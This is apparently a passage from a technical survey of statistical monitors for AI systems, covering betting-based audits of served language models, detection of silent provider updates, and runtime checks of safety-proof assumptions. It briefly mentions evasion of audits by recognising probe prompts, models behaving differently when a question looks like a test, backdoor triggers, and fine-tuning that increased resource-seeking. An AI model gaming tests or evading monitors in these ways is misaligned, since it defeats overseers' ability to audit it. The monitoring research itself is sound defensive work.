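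Test-time adaptation usually works without labels, so Schirmer and colleagues modify the flagging method of Amoukou and colleagues to flag predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, instead of training a second model to predict errors. As with the forecasting monitor, learning can change the scale of the scores. TENT, a common adaptation method, trains a model to be less uncertain, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer cases even if the errors stayed the same. Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold after each update by running the current model on the same labelled calibration set, normally 1,000 examples.

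The researchers tested the monitor on four image streams, with a tolerance of five percentage points and a permitted false-alarm probability of 20%. On pictures with severe added noise, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps with every adaptation method tested. It stayed silent on unchanged pictures, and on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. Four streams are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, but in these tests the monitor distinguished harmful shifts from tolerable ones, which is what an operator needs. In a separate experiment, they set TENT's learning rate so high that the model ended up giving every picture the same label. The monitor detected this soon afterwards, even though it relied on the failing model's own uncertainty.

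For methods that update only a model's last layer, the monitor missed severe shifts until it used each picture's distance from the model's typical example of a class instead of uncertainty. The label-free guarantee also needs a weaker form of Amoukou and colleagues' uncheckable assumption. Under this weaker form, wrong flags may become more common than in testing only if missed errors offset the increase. The weaker assumption held in nearly all of the experiments after the first few steps.

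## Auditing a language model for changes in behaviour from outside

A shop that lets its own model keep learning knows that the model changes. But if the refund agent runs on a language model that another company serves, the provider can change the model or the software around it without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a company's compliance documents may then differ from the one people use. The shop, or a regulator that approved an earlier version, can check for changes only by sending prompts and reading the replies.

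*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test for changes in a model's behaviour. The auditor sends each prompt to both the approved version and the current one, and scores each reply between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A gambler then bets that the two versions' scores have different distributions. The auditor therefore needs continued access to the approved version, or enough of its saved replies.

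### Betting that two versions differ

Each prompt multiplies the gambler's wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the approved version's score and b′ is the current version's. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier pairs to give higher values to scores typical of the approved version. Its values must stay between −q and q, for some fixed q below one half, so that the gambler can't lose everything. The number ε is a tolerance, which is zero in the simplest version of the test.

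If the two versions behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the payoff averages 1. Ville's inequality then limits the false-alarm probability to α, even if the network has learned nothing useful.

Suppose the approved version is rude in 5% of its replies and the current one in 15%, independently. The network has learned to output 0.25 for a polite reply and −0.25 for a rude one. The payoff is then 1.5 when only the current version is rude, 0.5 when only the approved version is, and 1 otherwise. Log-wealth grows by about 0.028 per prompt on average, so the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 106 prompts. A real audit takes longer because the network first has to learn these outputs.

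### Tolerating small changes

With ε = 0, the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. Testing this is of little use for a model that the provider updates every few weeks. Almost every update changes the distribution a little, so the test will eventually raise an alarm, and the auditor will learn only that there was an update.

Tests of exact equality can raise an alarm even when nobody has changed the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between the outputs of the same model on different inference software. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared pairs of providers that offered the same model. Their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in numerical precision and low-level software.

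Richter and colleagues therefore test whether the distance between the two distributions is at most ε. They define this distance as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all networks φ that the test allows. Under this null hypothesis, the numerator of the payoff averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is at most e^ε, the payoff still averages at most 1.

In the example, if q is 0.25, the distance is 0.5 × 10% = 0.05. The tolerance reduces the gambler's log-wealth by ε at every prompt. With ε = 0.01, she needs about 160 prompts instead of 106. With ε = 0.04, her log-wealth shrinks by 0.012 per prompt on average, and her wealth has less than a 20% chance of ever reaching 20 with this bet, although the real distance is above the tolerance. Richter and colleagues state that their test eventually detects every difference larger than ε if the network learns well enough, but no permitted network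 is good enough in this case. The limit on false alarms still holds, but an auditor should set ε well below the smallest change that matters.

A given ε is also hard to interpret, because the distance is not a percentage of toxic replies. Richter and colleagues chose ε by comparison with a change they considered harmless, such as different sampling settings for the same model. Even then, their estimates of the distance for some altered models kept rising as the network received more data.

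*API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that tests whether a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model. It allows for harmless variation in another way, by including in its null hypothesis the various ways an honest provider might run the advertised model. The audit counts as valid only if it flags each honest provider in the evaluation at most 10% of the time. This suits a customer who wants to know which model is answering. A customer who cares only about how the model behaves is better served by a tolerance on toxicity.

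### What the test detected and missed

For the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe replies to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With ε = 0, a permitted false-alarm probability of 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

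The false alarm rate, measured by comparing each original model with itself, stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. In a further comparison with 24 runs per model, 72 in total, the betting test raised one false alarm, while a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated after every batch, raised four. The difference is in the expected direction, but the counts are small.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks that were not meant to make it toxic. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the size of the effect of changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions within 4,000 prompts in every run. One version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. The test detected changes less often as the tolerance approached the real distance. For one model, two tolerances above the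 estimated distance gave false alarms in 3 of 24 runs. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more would happen by chance about 12% of the time, though errors in the estimated distance could also be responsible.

The translation experiment tested whether a model's translations had changed by more than they would if worked examples were added to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With the larger Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B, it detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Their average translation scores were 0.079 and 0.123, but adding examples to Llama's prompt raised its score to 0.121, so the tolerance was very wide. An auditor who sets the tolerance this way may accept a 50% change in the average score.

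The choice of score matters as much as the tolerance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more willing to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests, but the change would not have shown up in an overall score across all the questions.

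One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An auditor who tests only the default setting could therefore approve a model whose behaviour changes when someone turns reasoning off to save money.

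### Hourly checks for a few dollars a year

A test that scores two replies to each of several hundred prompts is affordable once a month but expensive every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that a one-letter prompt can be enough to detect a change. They send the prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record the log probabilities that the interface reports for the most likely tokens. Most changes to a model alter all its weights, so they usually shift these log probabilities. The researchers compared how well three methods distinguished small open models from 290 slightly altered versions.

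| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing whole replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the model's output. They search for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model normally chooses its most likely token at the lowest temperature setting, but its first token in reply to such a prompt varies between the two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, compared with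 0.88 at $67 for the closest competitor that also used only output.

Checks that use few samples still need a correction for repeated testing. Suppose an auditor samples one such prompt ten times an hour and raises an alarm if all ten replies are the same. For an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens, the probability of a false alarm in any hour is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512, so false alarms occur about every three weeks.

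Both teams used practical rules to prevent this, but the rules have no proven limit on false alarms. For log probabilities, a jump had to exceed the recent average by 12 standard deviations. On 189 endpoints over more than four months, this rule found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. The token method required a shift to last at least four days, and found eight such shifts on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public changelog entry about the provider redirecting an old Mistral model to a different one. The false-alarm rate is unknown because most of the suspected changes remain unconfirmed.

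These methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but they don't show whether the model has become worse. An auditor can best use them to decide when to run a slower test of behaviour.

A provider might also send only some requests to another model. Zhang and colleagues test for this by asking for random numbers, which different models choose with different biases. When 30% of requests went to a substitute, their audit detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that could be told apart well enough in earlier samples.

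### How Claude Code got worse

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become less capable. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them trading benchmarks and prompts to find out what had changed. Anthropic's later *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Later that month, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. In April, it added an instruction to write shorter replies, which made the agent's code worse. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20.

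*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this kind of change "version drift", in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model. Claude's API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested only the API would have found nothing. Anthropic's own evaluations also didn't reproduce the problems at first, and the company says users' reports led it to the causes.

One evaluation in a wider set eventually showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction about length. If the pass rate fell from a known 80% to 77%, even a gambler who bet on exactly that drop would need about 1,100 tasks to detect it.

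Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. If only 16% of requests in the rudeness example went to the changed version, the share of rude replies would rise from 5% to 6.6%. The best bet would then need about 2,500 prompts instead of about 100.

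### Chosen prompts and real conversations

An auditor who chooses the prompts can make the test's assumptions nearly true. She draws prompts at random, starts a new session for each, and sends the same ones to both versions of the model. A change in what customers ask then can't cause an alarm, and one reply can't influence the next prompt. She still has to avoid counting correlated answers as separate observations. For this reason, Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but treated the six answers as one observation.

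Someone who only observes real use has none of this control. Xie notes that exchangeability is hard to justify because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. For example, a rude reply may make a customer angrier, and their next message may provoke another rude reply. Only one version of the model answers each customer, so a wave of complaints after Christmas can also look like a change in the model.

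However, the auditor controls only the prompts. A provider could recognise a query such as "x" and keep the model's answer to it constant while its other answers change. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. The model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results, but he couldn't rule it out.

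Chosen prompts also miss behaviour that depends on a situation the auditor didn't think to create. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The Claude Code bug needed no secret trigger. It affected sessions left idle for an hour, which was common in ordinary use, but an audit made of single prompts would never have included such a pause.

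Real use has the opposite gap, because it contains only what people have already tried. If one request in 100,000 asks the refund agent to help with fraud, a shop that handles 500 requests a day will wait 200 days on average to see one, while an auditor can send dozens in a minute.

The shop can get some of both advantages by drawing past conversations at random from its logs, cutting each off before one of the agent's replies, and having both versions write the next reply. It should run the whole agent, including its memory and tools. It should compare only that one reply, because the customer's later messages in the log responded to the old version and may make no sense after a different reply.

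## Testing the model behind a safety proof: gridworlds, Markov chains and certificates

An auditor can exclude customers' behaviour from a comparison of two model versions by sending both the same prompts, but a proof about the refund agent has to account for it because the outcome depends on how customers respond. The proof might assume that a customer who is asked for a receipt sends one with probability between 0.7 and 0.8. That assumption can fail even if the agent doesn't change, for example because the shop stops printing receipts.

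Kurečka and colleagues test the null hypothesis that, after every possible history, the real process's probabilities for the next state lie within the ranges that the model allows. Within these ranges, the probabilities may change from step to step and depend on the whole past.

### A bet that is fair for a whole range

The running example is an agent that can try to move left or right along a line of cells. In the engineers' model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips one cell in the opposite direction. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so right moves succeed with probability 0.95 and left moves with probability 0.55, both outside the model's range.

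Take first an agent that always tries to move right. A gambler who bets against the model asks for a payoff of 1.1 on a success and 0.4 on a slip. Within the range, her expected payoff is highest when the success probability is 0.85, where it is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

The expected payoff is therefore below 1 everywhere in the range, so Ville's inequality applies. With the wind, her log-wealth grows on average by 0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step, so it reaches ln 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability, after about 67 steps.

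A riskier bet pays 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 on a success and nothing on a slip. Its expected payoff with the wind is 1.12, compared with 1.065 for the first bet. But a single slip takes all her money, so she reaches 20 only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which has a 38% chance.

The fastest-growing bet pays q/p on each outcome, where q is the outcome's real probability and p is its probability under the distribution in the range that is closest to the real one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here the payoffs are 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33, and the alarm takes about 59 steps. A gambler who doesn't know q can use an estimate instead, and the bet stays fair however bad the estimate is. If the estimate lies inside the range, p equals the estimate and every payoff is 1, so she risks nothing.

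### What the gambler has to learn

The sooner the gambler finds a good estimate, the sooner she can raise the alarm. Kurečka and colleagues compared three approaches on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time. Left moves provide less information about the wind than right moves, because a success rate of 0.55 is harder to tell from 0.65 than 0.95 is from 0.85. As a result, even a gambler who knows the wind exactly needs about 130 steps on average to raise the alarm.

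The most obvious approach is to estimate each transition separately. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) studies tests of this kind for Markov chains and how short their expected length can be. On the windy line, the gambler has to learn 26 success rates, one for each cell and action, although the wind is the same everywhere. She raises the alarm after about 2,100 steps, when the agent has been in each cell about 160 times.

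The second approach pools all the steps into one score. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) use the model to predict each next state and score how well the prediction matches what happens. Instead of raising an alarm, their monitor reports an interval that, with high probability, contains the true alignment between model and reality. Other versions compare two models or give more weight to the situations that matter for a task. Kurečka and colleagues turned the underlying bets into an alarm, which took about 1,200 steps to go off.

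The score depends only on how probable the model made the outcome, so the gambler can bet on slips but not on movement to the right. With 90% left moves, 41% of all moves slip, more than the 35% that the model allows. She therefore wins eventually, but even the best possible bet on slips takes about 380 steps.

If the agent tries each direction equally often, she can't expect to win. Slips then happen on 45% of left moves and 5% of right moves, which averages to the 25% the model predicts. The same problem arises whenever between a quarter and three quarters of the moves are to the left, because the overall slip rate stays within the permitted 15% to 35%, and no bet on slips alone can be expected to win against a rate that the model allows. The refund agent's monitor could have the same problem. If customers who write from a phone send a receipt 95% of the time and those who write by email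 55%, a score that pools them could show the assumed 75%.

The third approach, which Kurečka and colleagues propose, lets the operator choose features that describe each possible next state. For the line, they used the model's probability for a cell and the cell's coordinate. One number controls how strongly the gambler's estimate favours cells further to the right, whatever the current cell or action. If that number is set to triple the odds of moving right, the model's 75% chance that a right move succeeds becomes 90%, and its 25% chance that a left move slips to the right becomes 50%. The true figures are 95% and 45%, so a single number accounts for most of the wind's effect.

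The gambler doesn't know this number in advance, so she uses an equal mixture of 300 randomly drawn settings. Her log-wealth trails that of the best setting by at most ln 300 ≈ 5.7. The table shows how much worse she does on the windy line when she has to learn the number.

| What the bets use | Steps to alarm with the best fixed setting | Steps to alarm while learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each transition separately | – | 2,100 |
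| Score of the prediction | 650 | 1,200 |
| Prediction and coordinates | 175 | 350 |
| The true probabilities | 130 | – |

### Why betting loses nothing here

Kurečka and colleagues prove that a single betting game is always enough for their models, although some other null hypotheses require an e-process. For every monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later on every history the model allows. A history that is impossible under the model triggers an alarm immediately.

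The theorem requires the set of permitted distributions after each history to be a convex polytope, as it is when the model gives an interval for each probability. The process must also be able to use any permitted distribution at each step, regardless of which ones it used before. The proof relies on this second condition because it switches from one permitted process to another partway through, and the combined process must also be permitted.

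Engineers may believe something narrower, that a move succeeds with one fixed probability, which they know only to lie between 0.65 and 0.85. An environment where the probability alternates between those two values would contradict that belief but is consistent with the interval model, so a betting monitor for the interval model has nothing to detect. The theorem doesn't cover tests of the narrower belief. It also guarantees only that a good betting monitor exists, and the gap between 2,100 and 350 steps on the windy line shows how much still depends on finding one.

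### Results on 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues tested the monitors on 925 combinations of environment, error in the model and width of the ranges. The environments were 18 Markov chains, which describe systems such as communication protocols, and five windy gridworlds. For the Markov chains, the researchers distorted the model, not the environment, for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities in each row. They ran each combination 300 times, with 10,000 steps per run and a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%. In the 148 combinations where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

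The comparison of missed errors covered the 210,221 runs in which a gambler who knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The mixture monitor, which uses only features of the model's predictions, missed 5.0% of these runs. The score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the monitor that learns each transition separately missed 21.5%.

These percentages leave out the hardest runs. By a rough count, the model was wrong in 233,000 runs, so even the gambler who knew the truth failed to raise an alarm in about one in ten of them. The differences in speed were also smaller than on the line. The mixture raised its alarm earlier than the score-based monitor in 35% of the runs and later in 12%, and most of the rest were ties.

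Good features made a much larger difference on the gridworlds. The mixture detected nearly twice as many runs with the agent's coordinates as without them. With the coordinates, it detected three times as many as the score-based monitor, which missed 66% of the runs, and 5.6 times as many as the transition monitor. The test from *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* detected no gridworld runs, although it is optimal in the limit of very strict thresholds. In a large grid, the agent rarely visits the same cell often enough for separate estimates to become useful, and the limit theorem describes runs far longer than 10,000 steps.

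The gridworlds favoured coordinates as features because the wind blew the same way everywhere. A single broken door would affect only the transitions next to it, so estimating each transition separately might detect it sooner. Because a false-alarm guarantee holds for any choice of features, an operator who is unsure which to use can split the betting capital between several kinds of bet.

### Certificates and the robot on the hill

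A test of transition probabilities can also raise an alarm over an error that doesn't matter to the proof. Many proofs about random systems use the probabilities only to show that the expected value of a certificate, a function of the state, falls by at least a stated amount at every step. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) test that condition directly while the system runs.

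In the main example, a robot starts at distance 10 from its target and stops when it gets within distance 1. Each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 or 0.01 farther away with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. The distance has to fall by 9, so the robot arrives with probability 1 and takes 1,800 steps on average.

In deployment, the robot has to climb a hill between distances 7 and 3. The hill makes a slip more likely, most of all at distance 5, where it is steepest. If the hill is gentle and adds at most 1/16 to the probability of a slip, expected progress at distance 5 drops from 0.005 to 0.00375 per step. The robot still reaches the target, but the certificate's condition is false on the whole hill and the proof's estimate of the arrival time is wrong.

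One slip doesn't show that anything is wrong, because a quarter of all steps slip anyway. In a system without randomness, a single step in which the certificate failed to fall would settle the matter. Here the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps, so Giacobbe and colleagues give each step a score. They take the change in the certificate, subtract the change that the proof allows, and divide by a number large enough that the score never falls below −1. For the robot, the score is

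(change in distance + 0.005) / 0.02 = slip − 1/4,

where "slip" is 1 if the robot slipped and 0 otherwise. A slip therefore scores 3/4 and a forward step −1/4. Before each step, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and her wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × score. This is the bet on the refund agent's failure rate again, with a limit of 25% instead of 1%.

The expected score is at most zero wherever the certificate's condition holds. The probability of an alarm before the condition first fails along the robot's path is therefore at most the chosen level, here 5%.

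### Why a local violation is hard to see

On a steep hill that raises the slip probability to 50% at distance 5, a gambler who stakes nearly everything there gains about 0.14 in log-wealth per step. At that rate, an alarm would take about 22 steps. On the gentle hill, the slip probability at the same point is 31%, the best stake is 1/3, and the gain is 0.0099 per step. An alarm would take about 300 steps if the robot stayed there, but it keeps moving and the slope soon flattens.

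Even a gambler who knows the slope at every position gains only about 3.3 on average over the whole gentle hill, and she needs ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to raise an alarm. With slightly bad luck, the robot reaches the far side before she raises one, and after that there is nothing left to detect. A real monitor must also learn how much to bet as it goes, so it will often miss the gentle hill.

The problem is worse if the certificate falls faster than necessary elsewhere. Giacobbe and colleagues simulated a heated building and made its heating 8% less effective. The condition then failed at about 25% of the steps, where the average score was +0.015. At the other steps the certificate fell faster than required, which brought the average over the whole run down to −0.029, so a gambler who sets her stake by the average of all past scores would have no reason to bet.

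She can do better by giving more weight to scores from states near the current one. When the building returns to a temperature at which the condition failed before, she bets that it will fail again, and at other temperatures she keeps her money. Another option is to give more weight to recent scores. For each kind of weighting, the table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm and, if at least half did, the median delay in steps.

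| Change to the system | Steps at which the condition fails | All scores equal | Recent scores | Nearby states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts at 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts at 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
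| Motion controller, corrections 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Motion controller, corrections 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Weighting by nearby states works best for local violations. Across all 18 disturbed versions of these three systems, it raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for equal weights and 28% for recent scores. It doesn't help with the motion controller, where the condition fails everywhere. A violation at every step can also be too small to detect, as the 5% reduction shows. Giacobbe and colleagues prove an upper bound on detection time proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the average score during the violation, so a violation half as large can take about four times as long to find.

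Short faults are hard for all the monitors to detect. In one simulated run with a 256-step fault, none of six monitors raised an alarm. When the researchers varied how far back a monitor looked, or how near a state had to be to count, no single setting was best for every system. Splitting the money among five settings was often only slightly slower than using the best of the five.

Giacobbe and colleagues also monitored 16 pairs of neural networks, in which one network controls a system and the other is its certificate. They disturbed the systems with faults such as sensor errors and tested each run against three versions of the condition. The loosest version required only that the certificate's expected value not rise. Under that version, weighting by nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two methods in about 11%. Under the two stricter versions, which required the value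 to fall by a minimum amount on average, the three methods raised alarms in 72% to 81% of runs. These figures are harder to interpret than those for the building and the tanks, where the researchers could calculate exactly when the condition failed. Here, if a run raised no alarm, the method might have missed a violation or the certificate might have held along that path.

### Learned barrier certificates

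A barrier certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average as the system runs. If B is 0.05 at the start, the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. Engineers often train a neural network as the certificate, and it may satisfy these conditions on the training data but not everywhere.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test the assumption that B doesn't rise on average. The simplest monitor tracks B and raises an alarm when it reaches 20 times its starting value. This test is valid, but from many starting points the alarm can come too late. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm is raised only when B reaches 2, but the system may be unsafe as soon as B reaches 1.

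Their own monitor multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ × (change in B). It sets λ to the sum of past changes divided by the sum of their squares, or to zero if the sum of changes is negative. It also caps λ at 1/B so that she can't lose more than she has. Older changes count for less, and one from eight steps ago has about half the weight of the latest. Without this discount, the sum of changes would be B's current value minus its starting value, so an early fall could hide a later rise.

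The researchers tested both monitors from 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. On two systems with valid certificates, neither monitor's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% from any starting state. They then invalidated one certificate by adding a disturbance to its system. The adaptive monitor raised alarms in more than 5% of runs from 82% of the starting states, while the simple monitor did so from 18%. For a certificate that had been wrong from the beginning, the figures were 79% and 24%. A starting state counts toward these percentages even if its alarm rate is just above 5%, so they overstate how many runs the monitors caught. With a stricter threshold early in the run, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in about 47% of runs on each system.

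In the disturbed system, none of the million runs became unsafe. The alarms correctly showed that the certificate was wrong, but stopping those runs would not have prevented any harm.

Cao and colleagues also let the operator change the alarm threshold during a run. A "patient" monitor starts with a high threshold and lowers it to 1/α by the end, which avoids alarms over brief early disturbances. An "impatient" monitor starts below 1/α. They show that if a threshold schedule ever dips below 1/α, the usual guarantee fails for at least one evidence process. For the impatient setting they used most, the bound on the false-alarm probability rises from 5% to 13.6%.

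The researchers tried the impatient setting on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a bottle on a rack. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand, and made the arm stop when the monitor raised an alarm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor and in 19 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in the runs without a fault.

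Part of this success came from accepting a weaker guarantee, because the impatient threshold raised the bound on the false-alarm probability from 10% to about 27%. The arm left the workspace in 40 runs with a constant threshold that kept the bound at 10%, and in 65 with the patient threshold. Many of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for the evidence to build up. Stopping the arm also didn't help it complete more tasks. It completed 10 with the monitor and 12 without it. After the researchers corrected the arm's commands using the recorded runs, it completed 101 tasks and left the workspace once.

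### Why exchangeability is the wrong null hypothesis

A conformal test martingale applied to the robot's recorded positions would raise an alarm even if there were no hill. As the robot approaches its target, almost every new distance is among the smallest so far. A gambler who bets on low ranks would win at nearly every step and reach 20 within a few dozen steps, although the robot is behaving exactly as the proof assumes.

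Ranking slips instead of positions removes this trend but doesn't solve the problem. On the line, the interval model allows a move to succeed with probability 0.85 in some cells and 0.65 in others. As the agent travels from the first group of cells to the second, slips become more common and their order is no longer random, so a test of exchangeability could raise an alarm over variation that the model permits.

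Such a test can also miss a model that has been wrong from the start. If the agent always tries to move right in a steady wind, its successes are exchangeable, even though its success rate of 0.95 is outside the permitted range. The proof assumes particular limits on what happens next, and the data can change while staying within them. The betting monitors compare each step with the limits that apply in the current state, so dependence between steps doesn't affect their false-alarm guarantee.

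### Agents that should be playing an equilibrium

Proofs about several agents may instead assume that they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain on average by changing strategy alone. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) test this assumption in repeated games. After each round, the monitor calculates how much more or less each player would have earned from every alternative action, given what the others did. One gambler for each player and alternative bets that the alternative is better on average. A game with two players and two actions each has four gamblers, so each gambler's wealth must reach 4/0.05 = 80 instead of 20 to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%. Since a tiny advantage could take arbitrarily long to find, the detection guarantee covers only advantages of at least some margin η. With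 payoffs between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, the bound on the expected detection time is about 10,200 rounds. The test doesn't require specifying which equilibrium the players should use, but it does require the payoffs they would have received from actions they didn't take. The analysis also assumes that the players' joint actions come independently from the same distribution in every round, which agents that learn from earlier rounds would violate. In games where actions also change the state of the environment, checking for an equilibrium would require knowing how whole alternative histories would have unfolded, so Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether each agent follows a given policy. They compare how probable its actions are under that policy and under a suspected alternative.

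## Why a check that raises no alarm gives only probabilistic soundness

Almost all guarantees for these monitors limit false alarms. An operator who relies on a proof also needs to know what it means when a monitor raises no alarm, because the proof guarantees nothing if its assumption has failed undetected.

### Why no record can settle a failure rate

Suppose the refund agent must never pay the same refund twice, but does so at task 40. In runtime verification, the study of checking programs while they run, the record up to that point is a bad prefix, because every possible continuation of it breaks the rule. A good prefix is a record that guarantees the rule holds however the run continues. The rule against double payment has no good prefixes, since the next task could always break it. But if the monitor finds no double payment in the record, it is at least certain that none has happened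 so far.

No finite record can prove or refute the assumption that the agent fails on at most 1% of tasks, because every finite record is possible whether the assumption is true or false. The assumption therefore has neither good nor bad prefixes. For example, ten failures in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ when the failure rate is 1% and the assumption is true. When the rate is 5% and the assumption is false, the probability of 1,000 tasks without a failure is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

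If the tasks were independent and the failure rate constant, an infinite record would reveal that rate with probability 1, because the share of failures would converge to it. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) examines what a monitor can achieve with finite records. It considers two models, one correct and one faulty, of a system whose internal state the monitor can't see. The models are distinguishable if, for every ε > 0, some monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε under the faulty model and at most ε under the correct one. The paper proves that two models are distinguishable exactly when some set of infinite records has probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other.

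Constant failure rates of 1% and 3% meet this condition, but some different models can't be told apart from a single run. Suppose the supplier uses a random draw on launch day to install either a careful or a careless version of the agent, and the shop wants to know whether the careless version had a 50% or 60% chance of being picked. Even if a long run shows which version the shop received, it gives little evidence about those odds, because the draw happened only once.

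For distinguishable models, Kiefer and Sistla construct a monitor that is certain to raise an alarm eventually if the system is faulty, and that stays silent forever with probability at least 1 − ε if the system is correct. The monitor never confirms that the system is correct, so silence at task 500 could mean a correct system or a fault that hasn't been detected yet. The result also requires a specific faulty model. "More than 1%" isn't specific enough, because it includes a rate of 1.001%, which a 5% test would hardly ever detect within 500 tasks.

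### Why tolerating errors isn't enough

*On Probabilistic Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, shows that allowing a monitor a few wrong verdicts does not let it cover more properties of single runs if it has no information about the system. A monitor is usually called sound if every run it accepts has the property and every run it rejects lacks it. The paper's probabilistic version requires only that, in every system, the probability of acceptance is no higher than the probability that a run has the property, and the probability of rejection is no higher than the probability that a run lacks it.

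The two definitions are equivalent. If a monitor wrongly accepts even one run, some system produces only that run. In that system the monitor accepts with probability 1, although the property has probability 0. Allowing the monitor to accept, for example, twice as often as the property holds doesn't help, because twice zero is zero. Aceto and colleagues conclude that to do more, a monitor needs either random choices or some information about the system.

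A little information about the system can be enough to monitor a rule that has no good or bad prefixes. One such rule is that every request eventually gets an answer, because a late answer may still come and a later request may go unanswered. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) gives a monitor for such rules, assuming that the system is a finite Markov chain in which every possible transition has at least some known probability p_min. The monitor gives the verdict that would be right if the run had already shown every transition.

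The verdict can be wrong only if the loop of states in which the system now moves has an exit that the run hasn't yet taken. Fischer measures confidence by how much more probable the record is without such an exit than with one:

(1/(1 − p_min))^m,

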